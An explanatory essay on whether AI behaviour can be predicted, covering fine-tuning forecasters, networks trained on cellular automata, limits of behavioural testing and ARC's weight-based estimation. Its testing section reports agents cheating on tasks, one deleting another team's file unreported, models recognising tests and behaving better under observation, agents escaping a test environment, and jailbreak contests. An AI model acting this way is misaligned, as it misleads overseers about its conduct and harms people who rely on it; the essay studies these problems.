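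The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because when GPT-5.6 missed the behaviour a dataset was optimised to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Always giving that answer, without reading anything, would have scored slightly better than the researchers did. If we count only the intended behaviour, GPT-5.6 was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, while guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

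In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure. They reserved the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test, to imitate forecasting a new model's behaviour from experience with weaker ones.

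Leading AI models did little better than chance when simply asked for a probability. The team's own forecaster breaks the problem into four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure followed fine-tuning in earlier experiments;
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, in the judgement of an AI model that searches the data;
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any of the 16 failures;
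- how often the model already fails in this way before fine-tuning.

A simple statistical formula, fitted to the earlier experiments, turns these into a probability. On a test set in which the failure occurred in half the cases, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. Given one case where a failure occurred and one where it did not, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. The leading models without this help did so between 48% and 65% of the time.

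The forecaster never trains or runs the fine-tuned model, so its success counts against the claim that running a system is the only way to learn anything about its behaviour. But it is wrong three times in ten, which is far from verification. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models did better on those questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

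*From Data to Behavior* (Chen et al., 2026) describes a method that uses the model itself to make the prediction. The method averages the model's internal representations of the training data and adds the result to a forward pass of the model, which has not yet been fine-tuned. In one test, fine-tuning raised the rate of a hidden behaviour to 63.4%. The method's forecast of 23.2% was far too low, but searches of the data for keywords or related meanings found no sign of the behaviour. The forecasts took about a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of the fine-tuning.

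All these forecasters do best when someone has already named the behaviour to look for. Training on outdated bird names can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century, and a developer who checks only for deception and flattery would miss this. Ye and colleagues gave an AI model four guesses per dataset and no list of behaviours, and for 19% of the datasets all four guesses missed the intended effect.

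Fine-tuning a small model on 150 examples takes little compute, and a developer can then test the result or examine its weights. This doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can test for every possible side effect. The problem would remain even if a shortcut for gradient descent gave us the final weights at once.

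## What happens when neural networks are trained on cellular automata?

Neural networks can learn a cellular automaton's one-step rule from examples, often perfectly. Predicting many steps at once is much harder, and networks usually do better if they work through the steps in between. Automata are useful for studying what training produces because a program can compute the correct output for any input, which nobody can do for a conversation with a language model.

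### Learning the Game of Life

A neural network can compute a step of Life with a few weights set by hand, but training may not find such weights. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) measured how often it does. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position on a grid. Their smallest network for one step has 25 weights, and each further step adds 23. They worked out weights by hand that give the correct result for every board.

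They then trained 64 networks of each kind from random weights on a million random boards. A network counted as successful only if it made no mistakes.

| Steps predicted at once | Success rate of the smallest network | Width at which over half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 3 times the smallest |
| 2 | 0% | 4 times the smallest |
| 3 to 5 | 0% | more than 24 times, the widest tested |

Wide networks learned four steps more often than three, so the difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of steps. Springer and Kenyon suggest this could be noise, or that three to five steps are about equally hard.

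Success also depended on lucky starting weights and on the choice of training boards. Flipping the sign of one weight in a starting set that had led to a solution caused about a fifth of new training attempts to fail. The smallest network's success rate rose to 14% when 35% of the cells in the training boards were alive. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that such small networks never succeeded at predicting three or more steps.

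One step of Life is much easier to learn with a different activation function, which is the function each unit applies to its total. The output for Life must rise and then fall, which a polynomial can do but a single ReLU unit cannot. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) uses polynomial functions, and according to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), all 128 training runs succeeded.

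The low success rates from 2020 are therefore better evidence about small ReLU networks than about Life. They also show that training can miss a solution known to exist, so if a network fails to learn a shortcut for some automaton, we can't conclude that there is no shortcut.

### Predicting several steps at once

In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained a transformer on rows of 20 cells in which each cell's next value depends on five cells. There are about 4.3 billion rules of this kind, and the test used only rules that were absent from training. The transformer saw ten successive rows and had to work out the rule from them. Random guessing would get about half the cells right. The transformer got 96% right in the next row, 80% two rows ahead, and less than 75% three or four rows ahead.

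Telling the model the rule made it nearly perfect at predicting one or two steps ahead, but its accuracy at three and four steps was still only about 75%. The main difficulty was therefore applying the rule repeatedly rather than discovering it. Adding layers helped with this, and models needed at least 2 layers to predict one step accurately, 4 for two steps, 7 for three and 10 for four. We would expect this if each application of the rule uses up some of the fixed number of layers in a forward pass.

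*Beyond Memorization* (2025) uses the same kind of data but counts a prediction as correct only if the whole row is right. A four-layer transformer scored 95% for one step, 40% for two, and less than 25% for three or four. Training the model to write out the intermediate rows made it nearly perfect up to four steps. Without examples of intermediate rows, a model rewarded only for correct final answers in the right format learned to predict three steps.

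A model can also do more computation without writing anything down, by applying the same layers repeatedly. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, gave such models a Life board and a number of steps, and asked only for the final board. An ordinary network got 8.2% of the boards entirely right, and the best recursive model got 66.1%. The recursive model did almost as well on new starting patterns and on predictions up to ten steps longer than in training. However, small Life boards often settle, after which extra steps add little difficulty.

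### Small errors add up

Working step by step helps only if nearly every step is right. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, gave models eight successive 8-by-8 boards and had them predict the next eight. The models were not told the rule, which came from a family of 262,144 that includes Life. On rules that were not in its training data, a standard convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but only 18.9% of the sequences entirely right. A version of LifeGPT, a transformer built to predict Life, got 99.8% of the cells and 64% of the sequences right.

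Each sequence has 8 × 64 = 512 predicted cells, so if errors were independent, even 99.9% accuracy per cell would leave a mistake in about two sequences out of five.

Guo and Liu removed most of these failures with small changes to how information flows through the network. Giving each cell's token the cell's neighbourhood on the previous board raised the share of sequences that a two-layer transformer completed from 25.8% to 99.9%. A specially structured transformer with 2,600 weights made no mistakes on unseen rules, while a standard one with 6.6 million weights completed 52.7% of the sequences.

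They also compared Life with billiards, using diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a prediction. The models either produced all eight frames together or finished each frame before starting the next. Finishing each frame first raised the share of correct sequences from 42.2% to 99.9% for Life, but only from 99.2% to 100% for billiards.

Guo and Liu explain that a ball's later position follows from its current position and velocity, whereas Life's later states have to be computed one update at a time. This fits the idea that Life is computationally irreducible, though the models may have failed to learn a shortcut that exists.

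### Shortcuts and statistics

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, looked for the kinds of structure that models can learn from automata. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, without the rows in between, under three rules:

- **Rule 15**: a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Two flips cancel out, so after 48 steps each cell holds the value that started 48 places to its left. The models learned this quickly.
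- **Rule 30**: this is the rule from Wolfram's prizes. The models made no progress.
- **Rule 54**: a cell keeps its own value, flipped if either neighbour is a 1. The models improved slowly and were still improving as they received more computation.

Swapping the roles of the cell and its left neighbour turns Rule 54 into Rule 30, so a rule's description may reveal little about how easy its behaviour is to learn. Rule 30 is not impossible to learn, however, since transformers in another experiment learned to predict its result after eight steps almost perfectly.

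The paper uses "epiplexity" to mean the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It is roughly the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Rule 54 produces a lot of epiplexity. Rule 15 produces little because a very simple model is enough, and Rule 30 produces little because these models can't find any structure to learn.

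Finzi and colleagues then tested whether models simulate Rule 54 or find a way around it. They compared models that predicted the row after 64 steps directly with models that wrote out intermediate rows. Writing out a row every 32, 16 or 8 steps gave no advantage, but writing one every four steps helped once the models had enough computing power. Above that threshold, the four-step models suddenly gave a much shorter total description of the data, and their epiplexity dropped.

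Finzi and colleagues suggest that the direct models learned about gliders and collisions, which let them approximate the result without computing every step. This knowledge takes a long description because there are many kinds of glider and collision. The models that wrote out enough rows probably learned the short rule and applied it. This explanation is plausible, but Finzi and colleagues inferred it from the measurements and did not identify either method inside the networks.

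When a model can't predict the details, it may still learn which outcomes are common. The same researchers trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system whose states trace out a butterfly shape. They asked it to predict a state so far ahead that a tiny initial difference would have grown by a factor of about ten trillion. Knowing the starting state barely improved the predictions, but the model learned the butterfly shape reasonably well.

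### Automata with learned rules

In a neural cellular automaton, the rule itself is a small network. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, explain that each cell usually holds a list of numbers instead of one of a few states. At each step, the network reads the cell's neighbourhood and computes a change, which is added to the cell's numbers:

```
new state = old state + network(neighbourhood)
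```

To train the network, researchers run the automaton for a number of steps, compare the grid with a target such as a picture, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference. This directly constrains what the automaton does during those steps, but not what it does if it runs for longer.

Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, tested this with automata that grow a picture of a flower or a heart from a single seed. Training runs lasted 64 to 96 steps. The researchers trained ten automata in each of three ways, and all 30 reproduced their picture well at step 96. They then ran them to step 4,096:

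| Starting states used in training | Median error at step 96, flower | Picture retained at step 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 0.000066 | 2 of 10 |
| Seed and results of earlier runs | 0.00011 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, with some pictures damaged | 0.00043 | 10 of 10 |

The automata trained only from the seed had the lowest median error at step 96 for both the heart and the flower, but most of them later lost the picture. Accuracy at step 96 would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing an automaton for long use. Only the automata whose training included damaged pictures were good at repairing them.

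Zuo and colleagues also tried to tell which automata would keep their pictures by analysing how each learned rule acts on very small disturbances at a single moment. This test could not separate them, because some disturbances would grow in all 30. Running the automata did show which ones kept their pictures, at least up to step 4,096. But someone could have correctly predicted 28 of the 30 results from the training method, by guessing that only the automata trained from the seed alone would fail. The experiment used two pictures and one type of network, so this pattern may not hold more widely.

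*TextNCA* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model built as a neural cellular automaton. The model was trained to run for 12 steps, and its internal values were still changing at the end. Further steps moved them into a range that its output layer could not decode. Training with varying numbers of steps helped within the range of step counts used in training, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 60 to 101.

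Neural automata can also provide training data for other models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks with random weights to generate sequences of grids. Each sequence had its own rule, which a language model had to infer from the earlier grids. When the model was trained on these sequences first, its perplexity on ordinary text fell by up to 6%. Simpler automata worked best for code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text. Automata therefore contain structure that models can learn and reuse, but this doesn't show that the models could predict an automaton's distant future.

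### A learned rule that is still undecidable

Training can produce a network to which an undecidability theorem applies. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a network that learned one step of Rule 110 with 100% accuracy. The network turns each output into exactly 0 or 1, so errors cannot build up if every step is correct. On an infinite row of cells, anything undecidable about Rule 110 would also be undecidable about the network.

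We could still verify that such a network has learned the rule. If each output depends on only three cells, eight tests cover every case. For a Life network that looks at a 3-by-3 square, 512 tests are enough. A network that passes will apply the rule correctly on every board, at every step, even though no algorithm can decide the fate of every pattern. Whether we can verify a network therefore depends on which property we want to verify.

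### Why large models may be different

In most of these experiments, a network tries to predict an automaton, whereas AI developers want to predict the network. A transformer's failure to predict Rule 30 after 48 steps is evidence that Rule 30 is hard to predict, but not that the transformer's own behaviour is hard to predict.

The tests are also stricter than many questions about AI behaviour. One wrong cell makes the whole board count as wrong, and the starting boards are usually random. A developer may only need to know whether an answer is harmful, and two differently worded answers can be equally harmless. The prompts people write are also far from random. A large model could therefore be easier to predict than a small automaton, provided the question is coarse enough.

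In other ways a large model is harder to study. We can't check a language model by testing a few hundred local cases, because its next token can depend on all the preceding text. We know the rule of Life before training starts, so we can recognise a network that has learned it. With a large model, we usually have to find out what it has learned before we can work out what follows from it.

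## What can running a model establish about its behaviour?

Running a model can prove that it sometimes fails in a particular way. It can also put an upper limit on how often the model fails, if the tests resemble real use. Running the model can't prove that a failure never happens unless the tests cover every possible input.

### The case for testing

A test runs the same weights and software that customers get. Testers don't need a theory of what the weights mean or a formal definition of "dangerous". A single bad output also proves that the model can behave that way. If an agent deletes a file it was told to keep, its developers know it can do this, whatever they believed about its training.

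Developers rely on such tests when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes many of them. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing its own test results in December 2026. One of the tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines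 rates from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
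| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A company choosing an agent can use these figures without knowing what causes the differences.

Evaluators still have to detect any cheating that occurs when they run a model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have overlooked others.

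### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time we run it, and the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05 ≈ -3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This means that if the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those runs would have been less than 5%.

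If the runs are independent, five clean runs of each of 25 scenarios give 125 results and a limit of 2.4%. But if a model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, so there are only 25 independent results and the limit is about 12%.

Now take a model that fails once in a billion uses, and suppose that people use it a billion times a day. It fails once a day on average. A developer who runs a million tests before release has only a one in a thousand chance of seeing the failure. Even if all the tests are clean, they leave room for a much worse model:

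| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To reach the last row, the developer would have to test the model as many times as users run it in three days. After release, each use serves as a trial, and the developer can watch for failures and fix them. This is a sensible way to deal with wrong answers about train times, but it doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe.

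Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules, and these have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Such a search can reveal failures that random sampling would almost certainly miss. But if testers find none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use. Some researchers instead try to estimate the rate of very rare failures from the model's weights.

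### When the tests differ from real use

Suppose a model flatters the user in 5% of its replies to questions and 29% of its replies to statements. A test with nine questions for every statement will find flattery in 7.4% of replies. If half of what users write is statements, the model will flatter them in 17% of its replies. More testing with the same mixture would make the 7.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 17%.

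The 24-point gap in this example is realistic. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI study in which flattery scores differed by that much depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. Instructions also affect behaviour. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that strict warnings against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some warnings increased it in four of the models.

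One remedy is to test on real conversations. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI remove the last reply from a recorded conversation and let the new model write its own. This keeps the user's actual words, but the recordings can't include what people will ask next year or what they would have written in response to the new reply.

Agents are harder to test because what they encounter depends on what they have done. Testers have to simulate the agent's surroundings, including files, websites and colleagues who answer its emails, and any flaw in the simulation can affect the result. NIST describes agents that solved tasks by finding information that would not have been available in a realistic setting.

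The agent may also run for much longer in use than in the test. Most of the neural automata trained only from a seed eventually lost their picture. An agent that works for a month could likewise develop problems that don't appear in a one-hour test.

Testing can also be dangerous. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kuhn had this kind of danger in mind when he objected to running a powerful system to see what it has learned.

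### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer did best. The experiment prompted the models to look for tests, so it doesn't show whether they think about tests unprompted.

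There is some evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic looked for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models often don't mention what they have recognised. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the model writes that it is in a test, but warns that a model that doesn't write this may still be aware of it.

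More realistic tests would help, up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. The task alone could reasonably make a model suspect that it is being tested, however convincing the surroundings are.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one study in which open models behaved much the same whether or not they reasoned about being tested. It also mentions others in which such reasoning led to more refusals or less covert rule-breaking. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

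In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to an agent's task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single environment, and its author calls the findings tentative. Still, if Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, the 4.1% in Gray Swan's table may underestimate how often it cheats at work.

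Developers could measure this effect and publish it. Anthropic reported that internal signs of test recognition were linked to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

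The size of the difference between a model's behaviour in testing and in use can decide whether the model is acceptable. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the permitted limit is 10%. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model passed when it should have failed. If testers do observe bad behaviour, that is still conclusive evidence that the model is capable of it.

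### Santos-Grueiro's argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that some aligned and misaligned systems are impossible to tell apart by testing. The theorem has three premises:

1. Testers observe the system in only finitely many of its possible interactions.
2. The system can respond to cues that go with being tested.
3. Two different systems behave identically in every interaction that the test covers, and differently in others.

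The probability of any test record depends on the tester's moves and the system's replies. Since both systems reply with the same probabilities throughout the test, each record is as likely from one system as from the other, and repeating the test won't distinguish them.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. In the test layouts, the safe path always has guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48.4%.

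The first premise holds for language models, which have far too many possible prompts to try. The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion and doesn't need the second. Two calculators that agree on every sum we have tried, but disagree on one we haven't, also satisfy the third premise. We trust calculators anyway because we know something about how they work. The theorem establishes that a misaligned system could match a well-behaved one on every prompt we have tried, but not how likely this is.

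How much a double could misbehave undetected depends on the second premise. Ten runs drawn at random from ordinary use would have had a 99.9% chance of exposing the reckless agent. If tests were random samples of real use and contained no cues, only rare failures could stay hidden, and the rule of three would give an upper bound on their rate.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that the probability of any response can differ between test and use by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that cues carry about whether the model is being tested. A perfect cue carries 0.69 nats, which puts the bound above 1, so it rules nothing out. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million would require I to be no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is unrealistic if models can recognise tests as well as Li and colleagues found.

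One objection is that training is unlikely to produce such a double, because it favours simple solutions and a special mode for tests is an extra complication. In reply, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" if its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" if they mentioned deployment. The model did this perfectly on new requests. But the examples taught the behaviour explicitly, so we can't infer from the experiment whether ordinary training would produce it by accident. When the instructions were reworded, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained neither label. The Fable 5.2 experiment is more relevant to ordinary training, though its findings are much less certain.

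### How much of this is due to undecidability?

Undecidability explains very little of the limit on what running a model can establish. Both grid agents are simple programs, and anyone who read their code could tell them apart. Undecidability matters only for questions without a limit on time, memory or the length of the input, and running the system doesn't settle those either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Agarwal that finitely many observations can't generally certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. That would be true even if every question about programs were decidable, because the system could still behave differently on untested inputs.

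A failure that occurs once in a billion uses is a statistical problem. Running ten times as many tests drawn from real use, without seeing a failure, makes the upper limit on the failure rate ten times lower. More tests don't help with a model that recognises tests, because the extra runs contain the same cues. For that, testers need tests that are harder to recognise, or evidence other than behaviour. Santos-Grueiro recommends looking inside the model, since two systems that give the same answers in a test may compute them differently.

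## Can analysis of the weights do better than running the model?

For some networks it can. In May 2026, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, showed how to estimate the average output of an untrained network from its weights alone. Their estimates were often much more accurate than averages over many runs that used the same amount of computation. ARC hopes eventually to apply this approach to large trained models, especially to failures too rare to show up in tests. So far, the only trained networks it has succeeded with have a few dozen weights or fewer.

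### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe occurs on one input in 10¹⁸, and nobody could run the model often enough to see one. But a few million runs would give a rough estimate of how often each condition holds, and we could then multiply the three rates. We can do this only because we know something about how the model works.

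ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses this example to motivate the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for anything we can estimate by running a network on random inputs, reasoning from the network's structure can give an estimate at least as good with the same amount of computation.

If we average the outputs of 1/ε² random runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the outputs. With ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. According to the principle, every architecture has an algorithm that is at least as accurate and takes about the same time. The algorithm receives the weights and an explanation of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the list of weights. The explanation is written for the algorithm, and people may not be able to understand it.

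An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts and picks the first part at random after the explanation is complete. The algorithm then has to estimate the average output over all values of the second part.

ARC conjectures that a second program could build the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes. This program would have access to the random seed and every update, which is far more information than the finished weights provide.

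ARC calls an algorithm of this kind "mechanistic" but has no formal definition of the term. Michael Winer of ARC describes it as a rule never to assume that behaviour we haven't examined resembles behaviour we have. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random 20-bit inputs, and our only explanation of the network suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for the 100 inputs it had checked and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest of the roughly one million, which gives an average of about 0.0001. To estimate 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This rule would be useful with a model that behaves well only in tests.

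The principle doesn't conflict with the undecidability theorems, because it requires only approximate averages of computations that end. When ARC applies the principle to Turing machines, it stops every machine after a million steps.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. If both bets succeed, predicting how often one chess program beats another could take less computation than having them play.

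### Following a distribution through the layers

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the distribution of the inputs and work out how each layer changes it. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks. The inputs are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

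We can calculate the average output of a single neuron that computes ReLU(3x + 4y) without running it. The total 3x + 4y has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. If a bell curve is centred on 0, its average after ReLU is its standard deviation divided by √(2π), which here is about 1.995. Sampling would need about 85,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

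The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and may depend on one another. The network in the verifier example added ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Suppose a further neuron subtracts 1 from this sum and applies ReLU again. Its total has a mean of −0.202, but its average output also depends on how the total varies around that mean:

| What we take into account | Estimated average output |
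|---|---|
| Mean and variance of each unit | 0.238 |
| Also how the two units vary together | 0.153 |
| Also how lopsided the total is | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The first estimate is too high because it treats the two units as unrelated, although they are never both on. The second estimate accounts for this but still assumes the total follows a bell curve.

Means, covariances and lopsidedness are examples of cumulants of order one, two and three. Higher orders describe subtler features of a distribution, and for a normal distribution every cumulant above order two is 0. Cumulant propagation tracks them up to some order K:

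1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0 and whose variances are 1.
2. When a layer multiplies by its weights, compute the new cumulants with an exact formula.
3. When the layer applies its activation function, approximate the function by a polynomial and use this to update the cumulants. Most of the error arises here, because the method leaves out higher orders.
4. Repeat for each layer, and return the mean of the final output.

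This suits wide networks with random weights. Each neuron sums hundreds of nearly independent contributions, so the distribution of its total is close to a bell curve and the higher cumulants are small.

### What the method achieves on random networks

In a network with n neurons in each layer, a run takes about n² multiplications per layer. Sampling therefore needs time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that a version of cumulant propagation needs only n/ε², which is n times less. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and ε² of order 1/n² or smaller. The error is an average over random weights, so the method could do badly on a particular network.

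The case K = 2 shows where the advantage comes from. To track all the covariances, the algorithm multiplies n-by-n matrices, which takes about as long as n runs. Its error is of order 1/n², which sampling would need about n² runs to match. At a width of 256, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm takes as long as 256 runs, while sampling needs 65,536 runs for the same accuracy.

The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks of this width and checked its estimates against averages over 17 billion runs. With two hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was usually between 10 and 100, and sometimes over 100. With eight, sampling did better than the method's most detailed version. The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, unlike that of sampling.

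These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the programs often took longer than sampling in practice because nobody had optimised them for the hardware.

The advantage was larger for rare events. In one test, the algorithm estimated how often an output neuron's total exceeds 3, and could use about as much computation as 5,695 runs. If the total never exceeded 3 in those runs, the rule of three would only show that the rate was below about 1 in 1,900. Cumulant propagation estimated some rates of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%.

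In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates on deeper random networks, using any method, including sampling. The networks in the first main phase had 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team's account, reports that the team's covariance method did worse than ordinary sampling in that phase, and that the team replaced it with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

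Other contestants combined analysis with sampling. *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* describes an entry that ran several thousand samples and used cumulant propagation to correct their average. In the second phase, where the networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) weighted analysis at three quarters and sampling at one quarter, and did better than with either alone. So on deep networks, analysis could improve an estimate even where it couldn't replace sampling.

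### Small trained networks

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and cumulant propagation would leave them out. ARC therefore expects to need an explanation that indicates which ones to track. It reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

For deeper trained networks, it has published a set of test cases in ARC's *AlgZoo*. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. A network with ten weights can find it by reading first x and then y:

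```
after x:   a = ReLU(x)            b = ReLU(-x)
after y:   c = ReLU(y - a + b)    d = ReLU(-y + a - b)
```

The network picks x if c is larger than d, and y if d is larger. Since a − b always equals x, c is ReLU(y − x) and d is ReLU(x − y). So c is larger exactly when y is larger than x, and the network is right about every pair of different numbers.

ARC worked out these weights by hand after studying a trained network of the same size. In some regions, the trained network effectively compares x with a number that differs from y by about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the two inputs are almost equal. From the geometry of these regions, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured by running the network. To get an equally good estimate by sampling, ARC would have had to run the network tens of thousands of times.

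For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It could not do so for a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of the larger network's 16 hidden neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one number left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's other neurons have too many connections to analyse in this way, so ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well.

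In 2026 Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had already computed the accuracy of the 432-weight network exactly, but their code is private. Their figure, 0.953019, matches their sampling estimate to six digits. Two independent results would rarely agree so closely unless the sample was enormous, so both may come from the same runs.

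Jason Gross and colleagues used a related approach in 2024 on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They used their understanding of how each network worked to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, with much less computation than checking every input. Shorter proofs usually gave weaker guarantees, partly because the weights contained many small irregularities that nobody could explain, and a proof has to allow for their effects adding up.

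### Predictions from the inside of large models

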